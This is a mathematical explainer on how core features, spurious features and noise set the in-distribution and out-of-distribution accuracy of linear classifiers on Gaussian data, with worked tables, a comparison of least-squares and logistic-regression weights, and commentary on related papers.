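# How core features, spurious features and noise determine the out-of-distribution accuracy of linear classifiers on Gaussian data

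## Core features, spurious features and the Gaussian data model

A linear classifier assigns an input to one of two classes by multiplying each feature by a fixed weight, adding the products and taking the sign of the total. Training chooses weights that suit the training data, but some features that predict the class in that data may stop predicting it later. Researchers call such a change in the data a distribution shift.

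The usual example is telling cows from camels in photographs. A cow's shape doesn't depend on where it stands, so shape is a core feature, meaning that its relation to the label is the same in training and after the shift. Background also predicts the species, since most cow pictures show grass and most camel pictures show sand. But that relation can fail, so background is a spurious feature, or shortcut. *Recognition in Terra Incognita* (Beery, Van Horn and Perona, 2018) gave the example its standard form, in which recognition systems identified cows in Alpine pastures correctly but missed cows on a beach or classified them poorly.

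Much larger models show similar gaps. *A Sober Look at the Robustness of CLIPs* (2024) reports how well a version of CLIP, a model that matches images to text, recognises animals against common and uncommon backgrounds. The model recognised 97.62% of polar bears on snow but 70.91% of those on grass, and 87.76% of vultures against the sky but 41.84% of those in trees. It is unclear how much of this gap comes from the background. *Are We Done with Object-Centric Learning?* (2025) argues that reliance on background cues cannot explain all of it, and photographs taken in unusual places may differ in other ways too. The Gaussian model avoids this problem by using artificial data in which only the link between background and label changes.

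### The two-class model

Write y = +1 for a cow and y = −1 for a camel, with both equally common. Let a stand for the background attribute: a = +1 for grass and a = −1 for sand. The features are then

core feature = y + σ_c × (Gaussian noise)

spurious feature = a + σ_s × (Gaussian noise)

where each noise term is a separate, independent draw with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. In training, a equals y with probability ρ, so ρ = 0.9 means that nine animals in ten stand on their usual ground. The input has n_c core features and n_s spurious ones. It may also have nuisance features, which are pure noise around zero and carry no information about the label at any time.

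Several spurious features can encode the same attribute, as patches of one lawn would, or each can encode a different one. *Spurious Feature Diversification Improves Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (Lin, Tan and colleagues, 2023) gives an example of the second case, in which fur and background can mislead a classifier separately. Its camels have brown fur and stand on sand, its cows have dotted fur and stand on grass, and its dogs have black fur and stand on a floor.

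The means of ±1 are a choice of units, because a feature with means ±2 and noise level 2 carries as much information as one with means ±1 and noise level 1. Wang and Wang (2024), in *On the Effect of Key Factors in Spurious Correlation*, therefore describe a whole block of features by one number, its Mahalanobis distance, which in the present notation is n_c/σ_c² for the core block and n_s/σ_s² for the spurious block. The units matter when a training method is biased toward small weights, because a feature on a larger scale needs a smaller weight to have the same effect.

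This set-up comes mainly from two 2020 papers. Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski (2020), in *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization*, modelled training data as coming from several environments, such as different places or hospitals. Their core features have the same Gaussian distribution in every environment, while the mean and variance of the other features depend on the environment. They assumed unlimited data and asked how many environments a learner needs to rule out the unstable features. They avoided the word "spurious" because the label causes the unstable features in their model, so the correlation is real even though it can change between environments. Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues (2020), in *An investigation of why overparameterization exacerbates spurious correlations*, introduced the version with an attribute a, used finite training sets and added nuisance features to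 study the effect of spare dimensions. They point out that in real data, unlike in their artificial data, one group may have noisier labels than another, and the label may be a more complicated function of the input than the background is.

### Accuracy, groups and the function Φ

In-distribution (ID) accuracy is the share of correct predictions on new data drawn from the training distribution. Out-of-distribution (OOD) accuracy is the share of correct predictions on data where the relation between the spurious features and the label has changed but the classes are the same. Some papers use "OOD" differently. In *On the Impact of Spurious Correlation for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Ming, Yin and Li, 2021), an OOD input, such as a boat shown to a bird classifier, belongs to none of the known classes, and the task is to detect it.

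The label and attribute divide the data into four groups. Cows on grass and camels on sand form the majority, where a = y, while cows on sand and camels on grass form the minority, where a = −y. The two majority groups are mirror images of each other, as are the two minority groups, so a linear classifier without a constant term is equally accurate on both groups in each pair. *On how to avoid exacerbating spurious correlations when models are overparameterized* (2022) therefore uses two groups instead of four. Worst-group accuracy, the accuracy on the group where the classifier is least accurate, is the minority accuracy whenever the spurious features have positive total weight.

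Gaussian noise makes these accuracies easy to compute. Within a single group every feature is a constant plus Gaussian noise, and a weighted sum of independent Gaussian variables is itself Gaussian. The classifier's score therefore has a bell-shaped distribution, which two numbers describe completely. Let M be the mean of the score, counted as positive when it lies on the correct side of zero, and let S be its standard deviation:

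M = (sum of core weights) + (sum of spurious weights, each with a minus sign if its feature points to the wrong class)

S² = σ_c² × (sum of squared core weights) + σ_s² × (sum of squared spurious weights)

A prediction is correct when the noise does not carry the score across zero, and the probability of that is

accuracy within the group = Φ(M/S).

Here Φ(z) is the probability that a standard Gaussian variable lies below z. Some papers, including Wang and Wang's, write it with the error function, as Φ(z) = ½[1 + erf(z/√2)]. Doubling every weight doubles both M and S, so only the proportions between the weights affect the accuracy.

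| z | Φ(z) | Φ(−z) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.500 | 0.500 |
| 0.5 | 0.691 | 0.309 |
| 1 | 0.841 | 0.159 |
| 1.41 (√2) | 0.921 | 0.079 |
| 1.73 (√3) | 0.958 | 0.042 |
| 2 | 0.977 | 0.023 |
| 2.24 (√5) | 0.987 | 0.013 |
| 3 | 0.999 | 0.001 |

A classifier that gives weight 1 to one core and one spurious feature, both with noise level 1, has M = 2 and S = √2 in the majority, so its accuracy there is Φ(1.41), or 92.1%. In the minority the two features cancel, so M = 0 and the accuracy is 50%. With ρ = 0.9, the ID accuracy is 0.9 × 92.1% + 0.1 × 50% = 87.9%. A classifier that uses only the core feature gets Φ(1) = 84.1% in every group, before and after any shift. Adding the spurious feature therefore raises ID accuracy by nearly four points but lowers minority accuracy by 34 points.

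The score over the whole population is a mixture of two Gaussians, one for each kind of group, so that calculation has to compute Φ for each Gaussian and then average the results. Averaging the means first and then applying Φ gives a wrong answer.

### Ways to model the shift

The harshest shift reverses every spurious feature, so that all cows stand on sand and all camels on grass. Rosenfeld and colleagues allow for this case because they want a classifier that works in any environment, whatever its means. In *Malign Overfitting*, Wald, Yona and colleagues (2022) vary the shift by multiplying the mean of the spurious part by a number θ between −1 and 1. The spurious correlation has its full strength at θ = 1, disappears at θ = 0, leaving only noise, and reverses at θ = −1. They judge a classifier by its error at the worst θ, which is always at one end of the range because M is linear in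 θ.

In a milder shift, all spurious features still depend on one attribute, which points to the wrong class with flip probability q. The OOD accuracy is then (1 − q) times the majority accuracy plus q times the minority accuracy, so it is linear in q. At q = ½, the background gives no information about the animal. *On the Effects of Adversarial Perturbations on Distribution Robustness* (Wang, Pan and Wang, 2026) uses balanced test data of this kind, where OOD accuracy equals the average of the four group accuracies. The classifier in the example above would score 71.1% on such data.

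Spurious features that represent separate attributes can also flip independently, each with probability q, so a cow might have the wrong background but the right fur. Lin and colleagues extend this to K classes. After the shift, each spurious feature keeps its training value with probability 1 − p, and with redraw probability p it takes a value drawn uniformly from all K classes. Because the draw can return the correct class, the probability of a wrong value is p(K − 1)/K. For two classes this is p/2, which equals the flip probability q.

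The table shows how much the choice matters for a classifier with two core and three spurious features, all equally weighted, and negligible noise. Each spurious feature is wrong 30% of the time, except under full reversal, where it is always wrong.

| Shift | When the classifier fails | OOD accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Every spurious feature reverses | always: three votes against two | 0% |
| One shared attribute flips, q = 0.3 | whenever the attribute flips | 70% |
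| Each feature flips independently, q = 0.3 | only if all three flip: q³ | 97.3% |
| Each is redrawn among three classes, p = 0.45 | if all three land on one wrong class, or in half of the ties | 98.3% |

In the last row, all three features land on the same wrong class with probability 2p³/27. Two land on one wrong class and the third on the other with probability 6p³/27. The true class then ties with a wrong one at two votes each, and the noise picks the wrong one half the time, so the total error is 5p³/27. At p = 0.9 this gives an accuracy of 86.5%, and Lin and colleagues measured 86.6% in simulation.

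A classifier that used only the two core features would score 100% in every row. The first row suggests that its designer should remove the shortcuts no matter what else is lost, but in the last two rows the shortcuts hardly matter, and with noisier core features they could well be worth keeping. Many disagreements about spurious features come from the choice of which row to judge a classifier by. Lin and colleagues object to worst-case analysis because any model that relies heavily on shortcuts does badly under it, so it cannot explain why averaging several such models often works well in practice.

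Average OOD accuracy doesn't show how errors are distributed across environments. New values are drawn once for each new environment and class, so nearly every dog can be misclassified as a cow in one environment, while nearly every dog is classified correctly in most others. An OOD accuracy of 98.3% can therefore mean a few errors in every environment or total failure on one class in a few environments. The formula doesn't distinguish between these cases, though the difference would matter to a user.

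Real shifts do not always fit one of these patterns. Li, Kumar and Pathak (2025), in *Generative Classifiers Avoid Shortcut Solutions*, distinguish subpopulation shift from domain shift. In subpopulation shift, groups already seen in training matter more than their share of the training data suggests, as with the rare blond men in a set of celebrity portraits. In domain shift, the data come from a new source, such as tissue slides from a fourth hospital after training on three. A flipping attribute describes the portraits well. A change in the spurious means or a redraw probably fits the hospital slides better, since the new slides may carry staining artefacts that point in no consistent direction.

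### Three meanings of "overlap"

Unless qualified, "overlap" means the number of core or spurious features that two separately trained models both use. For example, if one model uses shape and background and another uses shape and fur, they overlap in one core feature, shape, and no spurious ones. Overlap matters when combining the models because each shared feature enters the combination twice.

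Core and spurious features can also have correlated noise. Bright sunlight, for instance, might shift the measurements of an animal's outline and of the grass behind it in the same direction. S² then gains a term for each correlated pair. In the example with one feature of each kind, a noise correlation of 0.5 raises S from 1.41 to 1.73 and lowers the majority accuracy from 92.1% to 87.6%. *Spurious Correlation-Aware Embedding Regularization for Worst-Group Robustness* (2025) treats this general case, in which the best weight for a spurious feature depends partly on the correlation between its noise and the core features' noise. The basic model sets all such correlations to zero.

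The class distributions may overlap, so that even a classifier that ignores the background misclassifies some cows as camels. The amount of overlap depends on the noise level and the number of features. With equal weights on n_c core features, M/S is √n_c/σ_c, and no other weighting of the core features gives a higher ratio. Li and colleagues use a single core feature with σ_c = 0.15, which gives a ratio of 6.7 and almost no overlap. Sagawa and colleagues use 100 core features in their simulations, but with σ_c = 10, so the ratio is only 1 and even the best classifier that uses only core features is wrong on 15.9% of examples. Their spurious features have a noise level of 1, which makes the attribute far easier to predict from the data than the label.

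## Exact accuracy of a fixed linear classifier before and after a shift

The accuracy of a linear classifier on Gaussian data depends only on its weights and the distribution of the data, so the same formula gives its accuracy before and after a shift. The formula applies whether the weights were learned in training or picked by hand.

### Deriving the formula

The score is w·x, where x lists the features of one input and w lists the weights. We can derive the accuracy within one group, Φ(M/S), in four steps that also hold when the noise is correlated.

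1. Multiply the score by the label y. The product y(w·x) is positive exactly when the prediction is correct, for cows and camels alike.
2. Write μ for the mean of yx within the group, which is a list of +1s with a −1 for each spurious feature that disagrees with the label.
3. Find the mean and variance of the product. The mean is w·μ. The variance is wᵀΣw, which stands for the sum of w_i w_j Σ_ij over all pairs of features, where Σ_ij is the covariance between the noise in features i and j. With independent noise only the terms with i = j remain, and they add up to the S² of the basic model.
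4. Write the product, which is Gaussian, as w·μ + √(wᵀΣw) × Z, where Z is a standard Gaussian variable. It is positive when Z exceeds −w·μ/√(wᵀΣw), and because the bell curve is symmetric, the probability of that is

accuracy within the group = Φ(w·μ / √(wᵀΣw)).

Only the last step uses the Gaussian assumption, and it requires only the score to be Gaussian, not each feature. A score that sums many independent features of similar weight is nearly Gaussian even if the features aren't, so the formula can still be a good approximation in that case.

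Some classifiers also add a constant b to the score. Pan, Wang and colleagues include one in *Guiding Data Allocation for Robust Subpopulation Generalization* (2026) because they study training sets in which one class may outnumber the other. The numerator becomes w·μ + yb, so a positive constant raises accuracy on cows and lowers it on camels. With four core features, each with weight 1 and noise level 2, w·μ and √(wᵀΣw) both equal 4. Without a constant, the accuracy is Φ(1) = 84.1% on both classes. With b = 1, it is 89.4% on cows and 77.3% on camels, an average of 83.4%. The constant therefore doesn't help when the classes are equally common and mirror each other, as in the basic model.

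Two recent papers print the formula with errors. Wang and colleagues drop a factor of ½ in their main text, which would give a perfect classifier an accuracy of 150%, though their appendix has the correct version. Pan and colleagues leave out a factor of y in the numerator. As printed, their formula would give every classifier an average accuracy of 50% over the four groups. Their numerical results must come from the correct version, since they report 92.1% for balanced training data when the core and spurious blocks both have a Mahalanobis distance of 2. This equals Φ(√2), the accuracy of a classifier that ignores the spurious block. Pan and colleagues also evaluated 117,649 other mixes of the four groups and found that the best tenth all reached at least 91.8%, so many unbalanced training sets do almost as well as the balanced one.

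If a shift changes only how often the spurious features agree with the label, the accuracy within each group stays the same, and only each group's share in the overall average changes.

### Equal weights on every feature

Suppose that all features have means of ±1 and the same noise level σ, and that the classifier gives each of them weight 1. The sum of the means grows in proportion to the number of features, but the standard deviation of the noise grows only with its square root. If the spurious features always agree with the label in training, the formula gives

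ID accuracy = Φ(√(n_c + n_s)/σ)

core-only accuracy = Φ(√n_c/σ)

accuracy after full reversal = Φ((n_c − n_s)/(σ√(n_c + n_s))).

Equal weights are a natural choice here, because no other weights give a higher accuracy while every feature agrees with the label.

With n_c = 4, n_s = 5 and σ = 2, the classifier that uses all nine features has an ID accuracy of Φ(1.5) = 93.3%. A classifier that uses only the four core features has an accuracy of Φ(1) = 84.1% before and after the shift. If all the spurious features reverse, the nine-feature classifier's accuracy falls to Φ(−0.167) = 43.4%, slightly worse than guessing. These figures, like the others calculated from the formula, are not measurements of trained systems.

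Accuracy after the reversal depends heavily on whether core or spurious features are more numerous. With equal numbers, they cancel and the accuracy is 50%. With three times as many spurious features as core ones, the accuracy is exactly as far below 50% as the core-only accuracy is above it, so twelve spurious features in the example would give 15.9%.

### When all the spurious features share one attribute

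Full reversal is an extreme case. If the five spurious features are patches of the same background, which flips with probability q, the result is

OOD accuracy = (1 − q) × 93.3% + q × 43.4%.

This line crosses the core-only accuracy of 84.1% at q ≈ 0.18. After the shift, the shortcut still improves accuracy if q is below that value and reduces it if q is above. At q = 0.1, for example, the nine-feature classifier has an accuracy of 88.3%, even though it does badly on examples with a misleading background.

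If the background agrees with the label in only a share ρ of the training examples, the ID accuracy is the value of the same line at q = 1 − ρ. With ρ = 0.95, it is 90.8% instead of 93.3%. With ρ below about 0.82, giving the background equal weight lowers accuracy even before any shift.

The break-even point depends strongly on the noise level:

| σ | Core features only | All features, background agrees | All features, background disagrees | Break-even q |
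|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 69.1% | 77.3% | 46.7% | 0.27 |
| 2 | 84.1% | 93.3% | 43.4% | 0.18 |
| 1 | 97.7% | 99.9% | 36.9% | 0.034 |
| 0.5 | 99.997% | over 99.999% | 25.2% | 0.00004 |

When the core features are less noisy, the shortcut lowers overall accuracy at a smaller fraction of misleading backgrounds, because the core-only classifier makes fewer errors that the shortcut could correct. At σ = 1 the core-only classifier misclassifies 2.3% of inputs, so the shortcut can add at most 2.3 points of accuracy. It adds 2.1 points when the background matches the label and lowers accuracy by 61 points when the background misleads. At σ = 2 the gain is 9 points and the loss is 41, so misleading backgrounds can be much more common before the losses outweigh the gains. With these feature counts, the break-even fraction of misleading backgrounds approaches 0.3 as the noise increases but never exceeds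 it.

The table changes the noise in both kinds of feature at once. When only one kind changes, equal weights rely too heavily on the noisier features, so here each feature's weight is inversely proportional to its noise variance. Reducing the core features' noise level from 2 to 1 while the spurious features stay at 2 lowers the break-even point from 0.18 to 0.11. Making the same reduction only in the spurious features lowers it to 0.16, and making it in both lowers it to 0.034.

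These break-even points compare a shortcut at full weight with no shortcut, but intermediate weights are also possible. Halving the weight of the five spurious features in the original example reduces the ID accuracy from 93.3% to 92.2%, but raises the accuracy when the background disagrees from 43.4% to 62.8%. The break-even point moves from 0.18 to 0.27. It approaches 0.5 as the weight approaches zero, because the gain when the background agrees and the loss when it disagrees become almost equal. So whenever the background agrees more than half the time, some small positive weight on it gives higher accuracy than zero weight, though the best weight may be far below the weight learned in training.

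The break-even point also matters when designing tests. On a test set with q = 0.1, the nine-feature classifier would score higher than the core-only one, and a researcher could wrongly conclude that it does not rely on the background. Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues (2025), in *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?*, argue that this happens with real benchmarks. They derive conditions under which a shift exposes a model's reliance on spurious features and find that most leading OOD datasets probably don't meet them, since models with higher ID accuracy generally have higher OOD accuracy on those datasets too. According to a related abstract, *On Domain Generalization Datasets as Proxy Benchmarks for Causal Representation Learning*, a test is reliable only if the spurious correlation reverses after the shift or weakens enough relative to the noise.

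The equal-weight model can become less accurate than the core-only model even if the spurious correlation only weakens, without disappearing or reversing. Suppose the spurious means shrink to a fraction θ of their training value, as in the shift that Wald and colleagues study. In the example, the equal-weight model's accuracy becomes Φ((4 + 5θ)/6), which is below the core-only accuracy of Φ(1) when θ is less than 0.4. This threshold is the same at every noise level, because changing σ multiplies the argument of Φ by the same factor for both models.

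### When each spurious feature flips on its own

Now let each spurious feature disagree with the label with probability q, independently of the others. If k of them disagree, the mean of the score is n_c + n_s − 2k, because each change from +1 to −1 lowers it by 2. The number k follows a binomial distribution, so

OOD accuracy = Σ C(n_s, k) q^k (1 − q)^(n_s − k) Φ((n_c + n_s − 2k)/(σ√(n_c + n_s))),

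where the sum runs from k = 0 to n_s and C(n_s, k) is the number of ways to choose k features out of n_s. This is exact. It is a special case of a result by Wang and Wang, who allow a different flip probability for each feature and sum over every pattern of agreement and disagreement. They point out that the accuracy is linear in each of these probabilities when the others stay fixed. Equal weights make the sum much shorter, since only the number of wrong features matters. With five spurious features, 32 patterns reduce to six cases.

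At q = 0.5 the six cases in the example are:

| Features that disagree | Probability | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.1% | 93.3% |
| 1 | 15.6% | 87.8% |
| 2 | 31.3% | 79.8% |
| 3 | 31.3% | 69.1% |
| 4 | 15.6% | 56.6% |
| 5 | 3.1% | 43.4% |

The average is 73.4%. A shared attribute with the same flip probability would give 68.4%, because half the inputs would fall in the top row and half in the bottom row.

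A simpler expression comes from treating the flips as another source of Gaussian noise. Let m = 1 − 2q, which is the average agreement of a spurious feature with the label: 1 if it always agrees, 0 if it is right half the time and −1 if it always disagrees. Each feature's agreement is +1 or −1, so its square is always 1 and its variance is 1 − m². Adding the n_s independent flips to the measurement noise gives

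OOD accuracy ≈ Φ((n_c + m·n_s) / √(σ²(n_c + n_s) + (1 − m²)n_s)).

At q = 0.5 the ratio is 4/√41 ≈ 0.625, and the approximation is within 0.01 percentage points of the exact sum.

The extra term (1 − m²)n_s explains most of the difference between the kinds of shift. At q = 0.5 the spurious features contribute nothing to the mean score, whether they flip together or separately. With a shared attribute, their joint contribution is +5 or −5, while with independent flips it is usually much closer to zero. If the spurious means shrink to zero instead, there are no flips to add variation, and the accuracy is 74.8%, the highest of the three. In all three cases, a classifier that uses the spurious features is less accurate than the core-only one because it still adds their noise to the score.

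The approximation is less reliable when accuracy is high. For five independent features with σ = 2, the approximation and the exact sum both put the break-even point at q = 0.268 to three decimals. With σ = 1, the approximation gives 0.201, but the exact value is 0.189. Most errors at σ = 1 come from the uncommon inputs on which several features flip at once, and a symmetric bell curve underestimates how often those inputs occur.

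Whether to keep spurious features can depend on whether they flip independently or together. At q = 0.2 and σ = 2, five spurious features raise the accuracy from 84.1% to 86.8% if they flip independently, but lower it to 83.3% if they share an attribute. Each feature is equally reliable in both cases, so a designer could not tell the cases apart by measuring features one at a time.

### How many independent features make a shortcut worthwhile

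The approximation also gives the number of independent spurious features at which they begin to pay. For m above 0, the classifier that uses all features beats the core-only classifier when

(n_c + m·n_s) / √(σ²(n_c + n_s) + (1 − m²)n_s) > √n_c/σ.

Both sides are positive, so squaring them preserves the inequality. The terms in n_c² then cancel, and dividing what remains by σ²n_s gives

n_s > n_c × (1 − 2m + (1 − m²)/σ²) / m².

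With n_c = 4, σ = 2 and q = 0.3, m is 0.4 and the threshold is 4 × (0.2 + 0.21)/0.16 = 10.25, so spurious features help only if there are at least eleven. With q = 0.2, m is 0.6 and the bracketed sum is −0.2 + 0.16 = −0.04. The threshold is then negative, so any number of spurious features helps.

The change from one case to the other comes at q ≈ 0.21 for this noise level. More generally, a single feature added at equal weight contributes a signal of m and as much noise as a core feature, so it helps only if its signal is more than half that of a core feature. This requires m > ½, or q < 0.25, even when the noise is so large that the variation from the flips hardly matters. The requirement is stricter at lower noise levels.

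At q = 0.3 a few spurious features are worse than none, but a large number is better:

| Number of spurious features | Accuracy if they flip independently | Accuracy if they share one attribute |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 84.1% | 84.1% |
| 1 | 83.2% | 83.2% |
| 5 | 82.8% | 78.3% |
| 20 | 87.1% | 71.0% |
| 100 | 97.5% | 70.0% |

In the middle column, accuracy is lowest, at 82.7%, with three or four features, and then rises towards 100% as more are added. Each feature is independently right 70% of the time, so the majority of a large enough collection is almost always right. Features that share an attribute act like one feature counted many times. As their number grows, they outweigh the core features, and the accuracy approaches 1 − q, the reliability of the attribute.

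The break-even formula doesn't cover m = 0, where it would divide by zero. In that case, each spurious feature adds noise and no signal, so every additional one lowers the accuracy and no number of them is enough to break even.

For m below 0, the formula still gives a number, but it is misleading. The spurious features now point to the wrong class more often than to the right one, so adding them can only lower accuracy. The formula misses this because squaring the inequality discards the sign of the mean score. At full reversal, where m = −1, it gives n_s > 3n_c, or more than twelve spurious features when there are four core ones. Above that threshold, the classifier is wrong more often than the core-only classifier is right. A user who knew that the features had reversed could benefit from them by giving them negative weights, but this classifier's weights are fixed and positive.

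### What one classifier loses when two groups need opposite weights

The best weight on the background is positive when the background agrees with the label and negative when it disagrees. In *Discovering Latent Groups for Robust Classification*, Garg, Aïvodji and colleagues (2026) use the accuracy formula to calculate how much accuracy is lost by using a single linear classifier for both groups. Their model has one core feature with mean ±μ_c and one spurious feature with mean ±μ_s, both with noise level 1.

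They first consider two specialists, each of which handles only one group. The majority specialist uses the weights μ_c and μ_s, and the minority specialist uses μ_c and −μ_s. On its own group, each specialist's score has mean μ_c² + μ_s² and standard deviation √(μ_c² + μ_s²), so its error rate is Φ(−√(μ_c² + μ_s²)).

A single classifier with weights w_c and w_s has to use the same weights for both groups. The ratio inside Φ is (w_cμ_c + w_sμ_s)/‖w‖ in the majority and (w_cμ_c − w_sμ_s)/‖w‖ in the minority, where ‖w‖ = √(w_c² + w_s²). The smaller of the two is (w_cμ_c − |w_s|μ_s)/‖w‖. Removing the subtracted term can only increase it, and w_c/‖w‖ is at most 1, so it can never exceed μ_c. It reaches μ_c only when w_s is zero and w_c is positive. The best possible error rate on the worse group is therefore Φ(−μ_c), and a single classifier achieves it only by ignoring the background. The difference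 from the specialists is

Δ = Φ(−μ_c) − Φ(−√(μ_s² + μ_c²)).

Garg and colleagues choose μ_s = 2 and μ_c = 1 to resemble Waterbirds, a standard set of bird photographs. With these values, the error rates are 15.9% and 1.3%, a gap of 14.6 percentage points.

This gap equals the ID gain from a shortcut. With μ_c = √n_c/σ and μ_s = √n_s/σ, Δ is the ID accuracy with all features minus the core-only accuracy. In the example with four core and five spurious features, that is 93.3% − 84.1%, or 9.2 points. The gap can't exceed the core-only error rate, so it is close to zero when the core features have little noise. It grows as the background signal becomes clearer, meaning as μ_s increases. Garg and colleagues describe it as growing with the strength of the spurious correlation, but the formula doesn't include the share of examples in which background and label agree.

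Garg and colleagues use the result to motivate a branching classifier, which sends the training examples that an early model gets wrong to a separate branch and trains specialised outputs for them. They write that separate outputs remove the gap, but this can't be right in the Gaussian model. The error rates of the specialised outputs assume that we already know whether the background agrees with the label, and the input doesn't contain that information. If the four groups are equally common, the background is independent of the label, so no classifier can average better than Φ(μ_c) over them. Accuracy on the worst group can't exceed that average, so the lower bound on error holds for the branching classifier as well as for a linear one.

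The branching classifier works fairly well on the bird photographs, with a worst-group accuracy of 88.0%, though one of the paper's comparisons suggests a different reason for this. When Garg and colleagues trained only the outputs and kept the image features frozen, worst-group accuracy was 42.3%. Most of the improvement therefore depends on retraining the features, which could mean a larger μ_c in the model.

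## How noise sets the weight that training gives a spurious feature

The calculations so far took the weights as given. Training sets the weights to the values that best fit the training data. With unlimited data, chance patterns average out, so the weights depend only on how noisy each feature is and how often the background agrees with the label.

### Least-squares weights

A linear classifier with one core feature x_c and one spurious feature x_s from the two-class model gives each example the score w_c x_c + w_s x_s. Least-squares training sets the weights w_c and w_s to minimise the average squared difference between this score and the label y.

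Let m = 2ρ − 1 be the correlation between label and attribute in training. When nine animals in ten stand on their usual ground, m = 0.8. This m is the training value of the average agreement from the previous section, and m′ is its value after the shift.

The average of x_c² is 1 + σ_c² and the average of x_s² is 1 + σ_s². Because the noise terms are independent, the average of x_c x_s is m. The label's average product with x_c is 1, and with x_s it is m. Setting the derivatives of the average squared error to zero gives two equations:

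(1 + σ_c²) w_c + m w_s = 1

m w_c + (1 + σ_s²) w_s = m

Multiplying the first by m and subtracting the second removes the right-hand sides and leaves mσ_c² w_c = (1 + σ_s² − m²) w_s. The ratio of the weights is therefore

w_s/w_c = mσ_c² / (1 + σ_s² − m²).

The denominator is the variance of the background feature within one class. Among cows, this feature has mean m, and its variance is the sum of σ_s² from measurement noise and 1 − m² from the cows that stand on sand. The core feature has mean 1 and variance σ_c² within a class. Least squares thus gives each feature a weight proportional to its mean divided by its variance, and it treats exceptions to the correlation as extra noise.

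Doubling the variance of the core noise doubles the spurious feature's weight relative to the core feature's, while more spurious noise lowers it. If the core feature has no noise, the spurious feature gets no weight, however strongly it correlates with the label, because the core feature already predicts every label exactly.

The table gives the weights and the resulting accuracies, Φ(M/S) in each group, for m = 0.8:

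| σ_c² | σ_s² | w_s/w_c | Majority | Minority | ID accuracy | Core feature alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.022 | over 99.9% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |
| 1 | 1 | 0.59 | 91.4% | 63.9% | 88.7% | 84.1% |
| 1 | 0.01 | 2.16 | 99.9% | 12.8% | 91.2% | 84.1% |

The correlation is the same in all three rows, but the classifier gives the background almost no weight in the first row and relies mostly on it in the last. In the last row, M is 1 + 2.16 = 3.16 in the majority and 1 − 2.16 = −1.16 in the minority, and S is 1.02 in both. Using the background raises ID accuracy by seven points and lowers minority accuracy by 71 points. After a shift, it still improves accuracy as long as the background points to the wrong class in fewer than 18% of examples.

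A ratio above 1 means that the classifier's prediction usually matches the background when shape and background disagree. With σ_s² = 0.01, this happens once σ_c² exceeds 0.46. At that noise level, predictions from the core feature alone would still be correct 93% of the time, compared with 90% for the background alone. Least squares can therefore rely mainly on the less accurate feature.

Holstege, Wouters and colleagues (2026) derive the same ratio for equal noise levels in *Whitening Improves Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Linear Probes*, but their classifier is trained on whitened data, in which features are uncorrelated and have equal variance. They also multiply the spurious feature by a constant γ, which divides its weight by γ and leaves its contribution to the score unchanged. In their simulations, which use the noise levels in the table's first row, ordinary logistic regression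 trained on 1,000 examples with many nuisance features still relied heavily on the spurious feature. The formula doesn't cover such finite-sample effects because it assumes unlimited data.

### When the shortcut never fails in training

If the background always agrees with the label in training, m = 1 and the ratio becomes σ_c²/σ_s². Sagawa and colleagues call this quantity the spurious-core information ratio, and it is 100 in their simulations.

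The same ratio appears in *Freeze then Train* (Ye, Zou and Zhang, 2022), which places the core noise in the label instead of in the feature. In its model, the best predictor on the training data gives the spurious feature a share of the weight equal to the core noise variance divided by the sum of the core and spurious noise variances, so each feature gets half when the two variances are equal.

Ye and colleagues then keep the features that a network has learned and refit only its last layer on data from after the shift, when the spurious feature has become pure noise. If the network has merged the core and spurious features into one, refitting can scale up this mixture until its core part is large enough, but that also amplifies the useless spurious part. The error then exceeds the lowest possible error by a fraction equal to the core noise variance divided by the spurious noise variance.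 They prove that larger linear networks exceed the minimum by at most this fraction after long training, provided the core noise is the smaller of the two. If its variance is a quarter of the spurious noise variance, the error is at most 25% above the minimum.

An experiment on Dominoes, an artificial image dataset, fits this account. Ye and colleagues took a pretrained network, trained it further on spuriously correlated images with varying levels of core and spurious noise, then refit the last layer and measured accuracy. The further training improved this accuracy when the core noise was lower than the spurious noise and reduced it when the core noise was higher.

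### Logistic regression

Most classifiers minimise the logistic loss, log(1 + e^(−y × score)), instead of the squared error, but the two losses can give weights with the same direction. *Cross-validation in high-dimensional spaces* (2018) shows that least squares on ±1 labels gives the same direction as linear discriminant analysis (LDA), which fits a Gaussian to each class with a shared covariance. According to *Minimax Optimal Early-Stopped Gradient Descent for Gaussian Mixture Classification* (2026), logistic regression with unlimited data also finds this direction if the classes are Gaussian with the same covariance.

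In this model, that condition holds when m = 1. If the background sometimes misleads, the background values of cows form two clusters, a large one around +1 and a small one around −1. Least squares depends only on means, variances and correlations, so unlike logistic regression, it can't distinguish these clusters from a single broad bell curve.

The difference is easiest to calculate when the background feature has no noise and always equals a. Grass is then ρ/(1 − ρ) times as common among cows as among camels, so with ρ = 0.9 it multiplies the odds of "cow" by nine. The log-odds of the label given both features is

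2x_c/σ_c² + a × log(ρ/(1 − ρ)).

*What to Expect of Classifiers?* (2019) derives log-odds weights of this kind for any set of two-valued features that are independent within each class. The expression is linear in x_c and a, so a linear classifier can match it exactly. *Softmax Attention on Gaussian Mixtures* (2026) proves that, among all possible scores, the log-odds is the one with the lowest average logistic loss. Logistic regression therefore learns the ratio

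w_s/w_c = (σ_c²/2) × log(ρ/(1 − ρ)),

while least squares learns mσ_c²/(1 − m²). With σ_c² = 1 and ρ = 0.9, these are 1.10 and 2.22. With ρ = 0.99, they are 2.30 and 24.7.

The least-squares weight is too high even for the training distribution. The score with the lowest squared error is the probability of "cow" minus the probability of "camel", which levels off at ±1 and so isn't linear in the core feature. The best linear approximation to this score may give the features different relative weights than the log-odds does.

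A small amount of spurious noise changes little. With σ_c² = 1, σ_s² = 0.01 and ρ = 0.9, a numerical calculation for logistic regression gives the following comparison:

| Classifier | w_s/w_c | Majority | Minority | ID accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Core feature only | 0 | 84.1% | 84.1% | 84.1% |
| Least squares | 2.16 | 99.9% | 12.8% | 91.2% |
| Logistic regression | 1.09 | 98.1% | 46.3% | 92.9% |

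Logistic regression is more accurate before the shift and far more accurate on the minority, so least squares gains no overall benefit from relying more on the background. Using the background helps up to a flip probability of about 0.27 with the logistic weights, compared with 0.18 for least squares. When both noise variances are 1, the two clusters overlap and the methods nearly agree, with ratios of 0.54 and 0.59.

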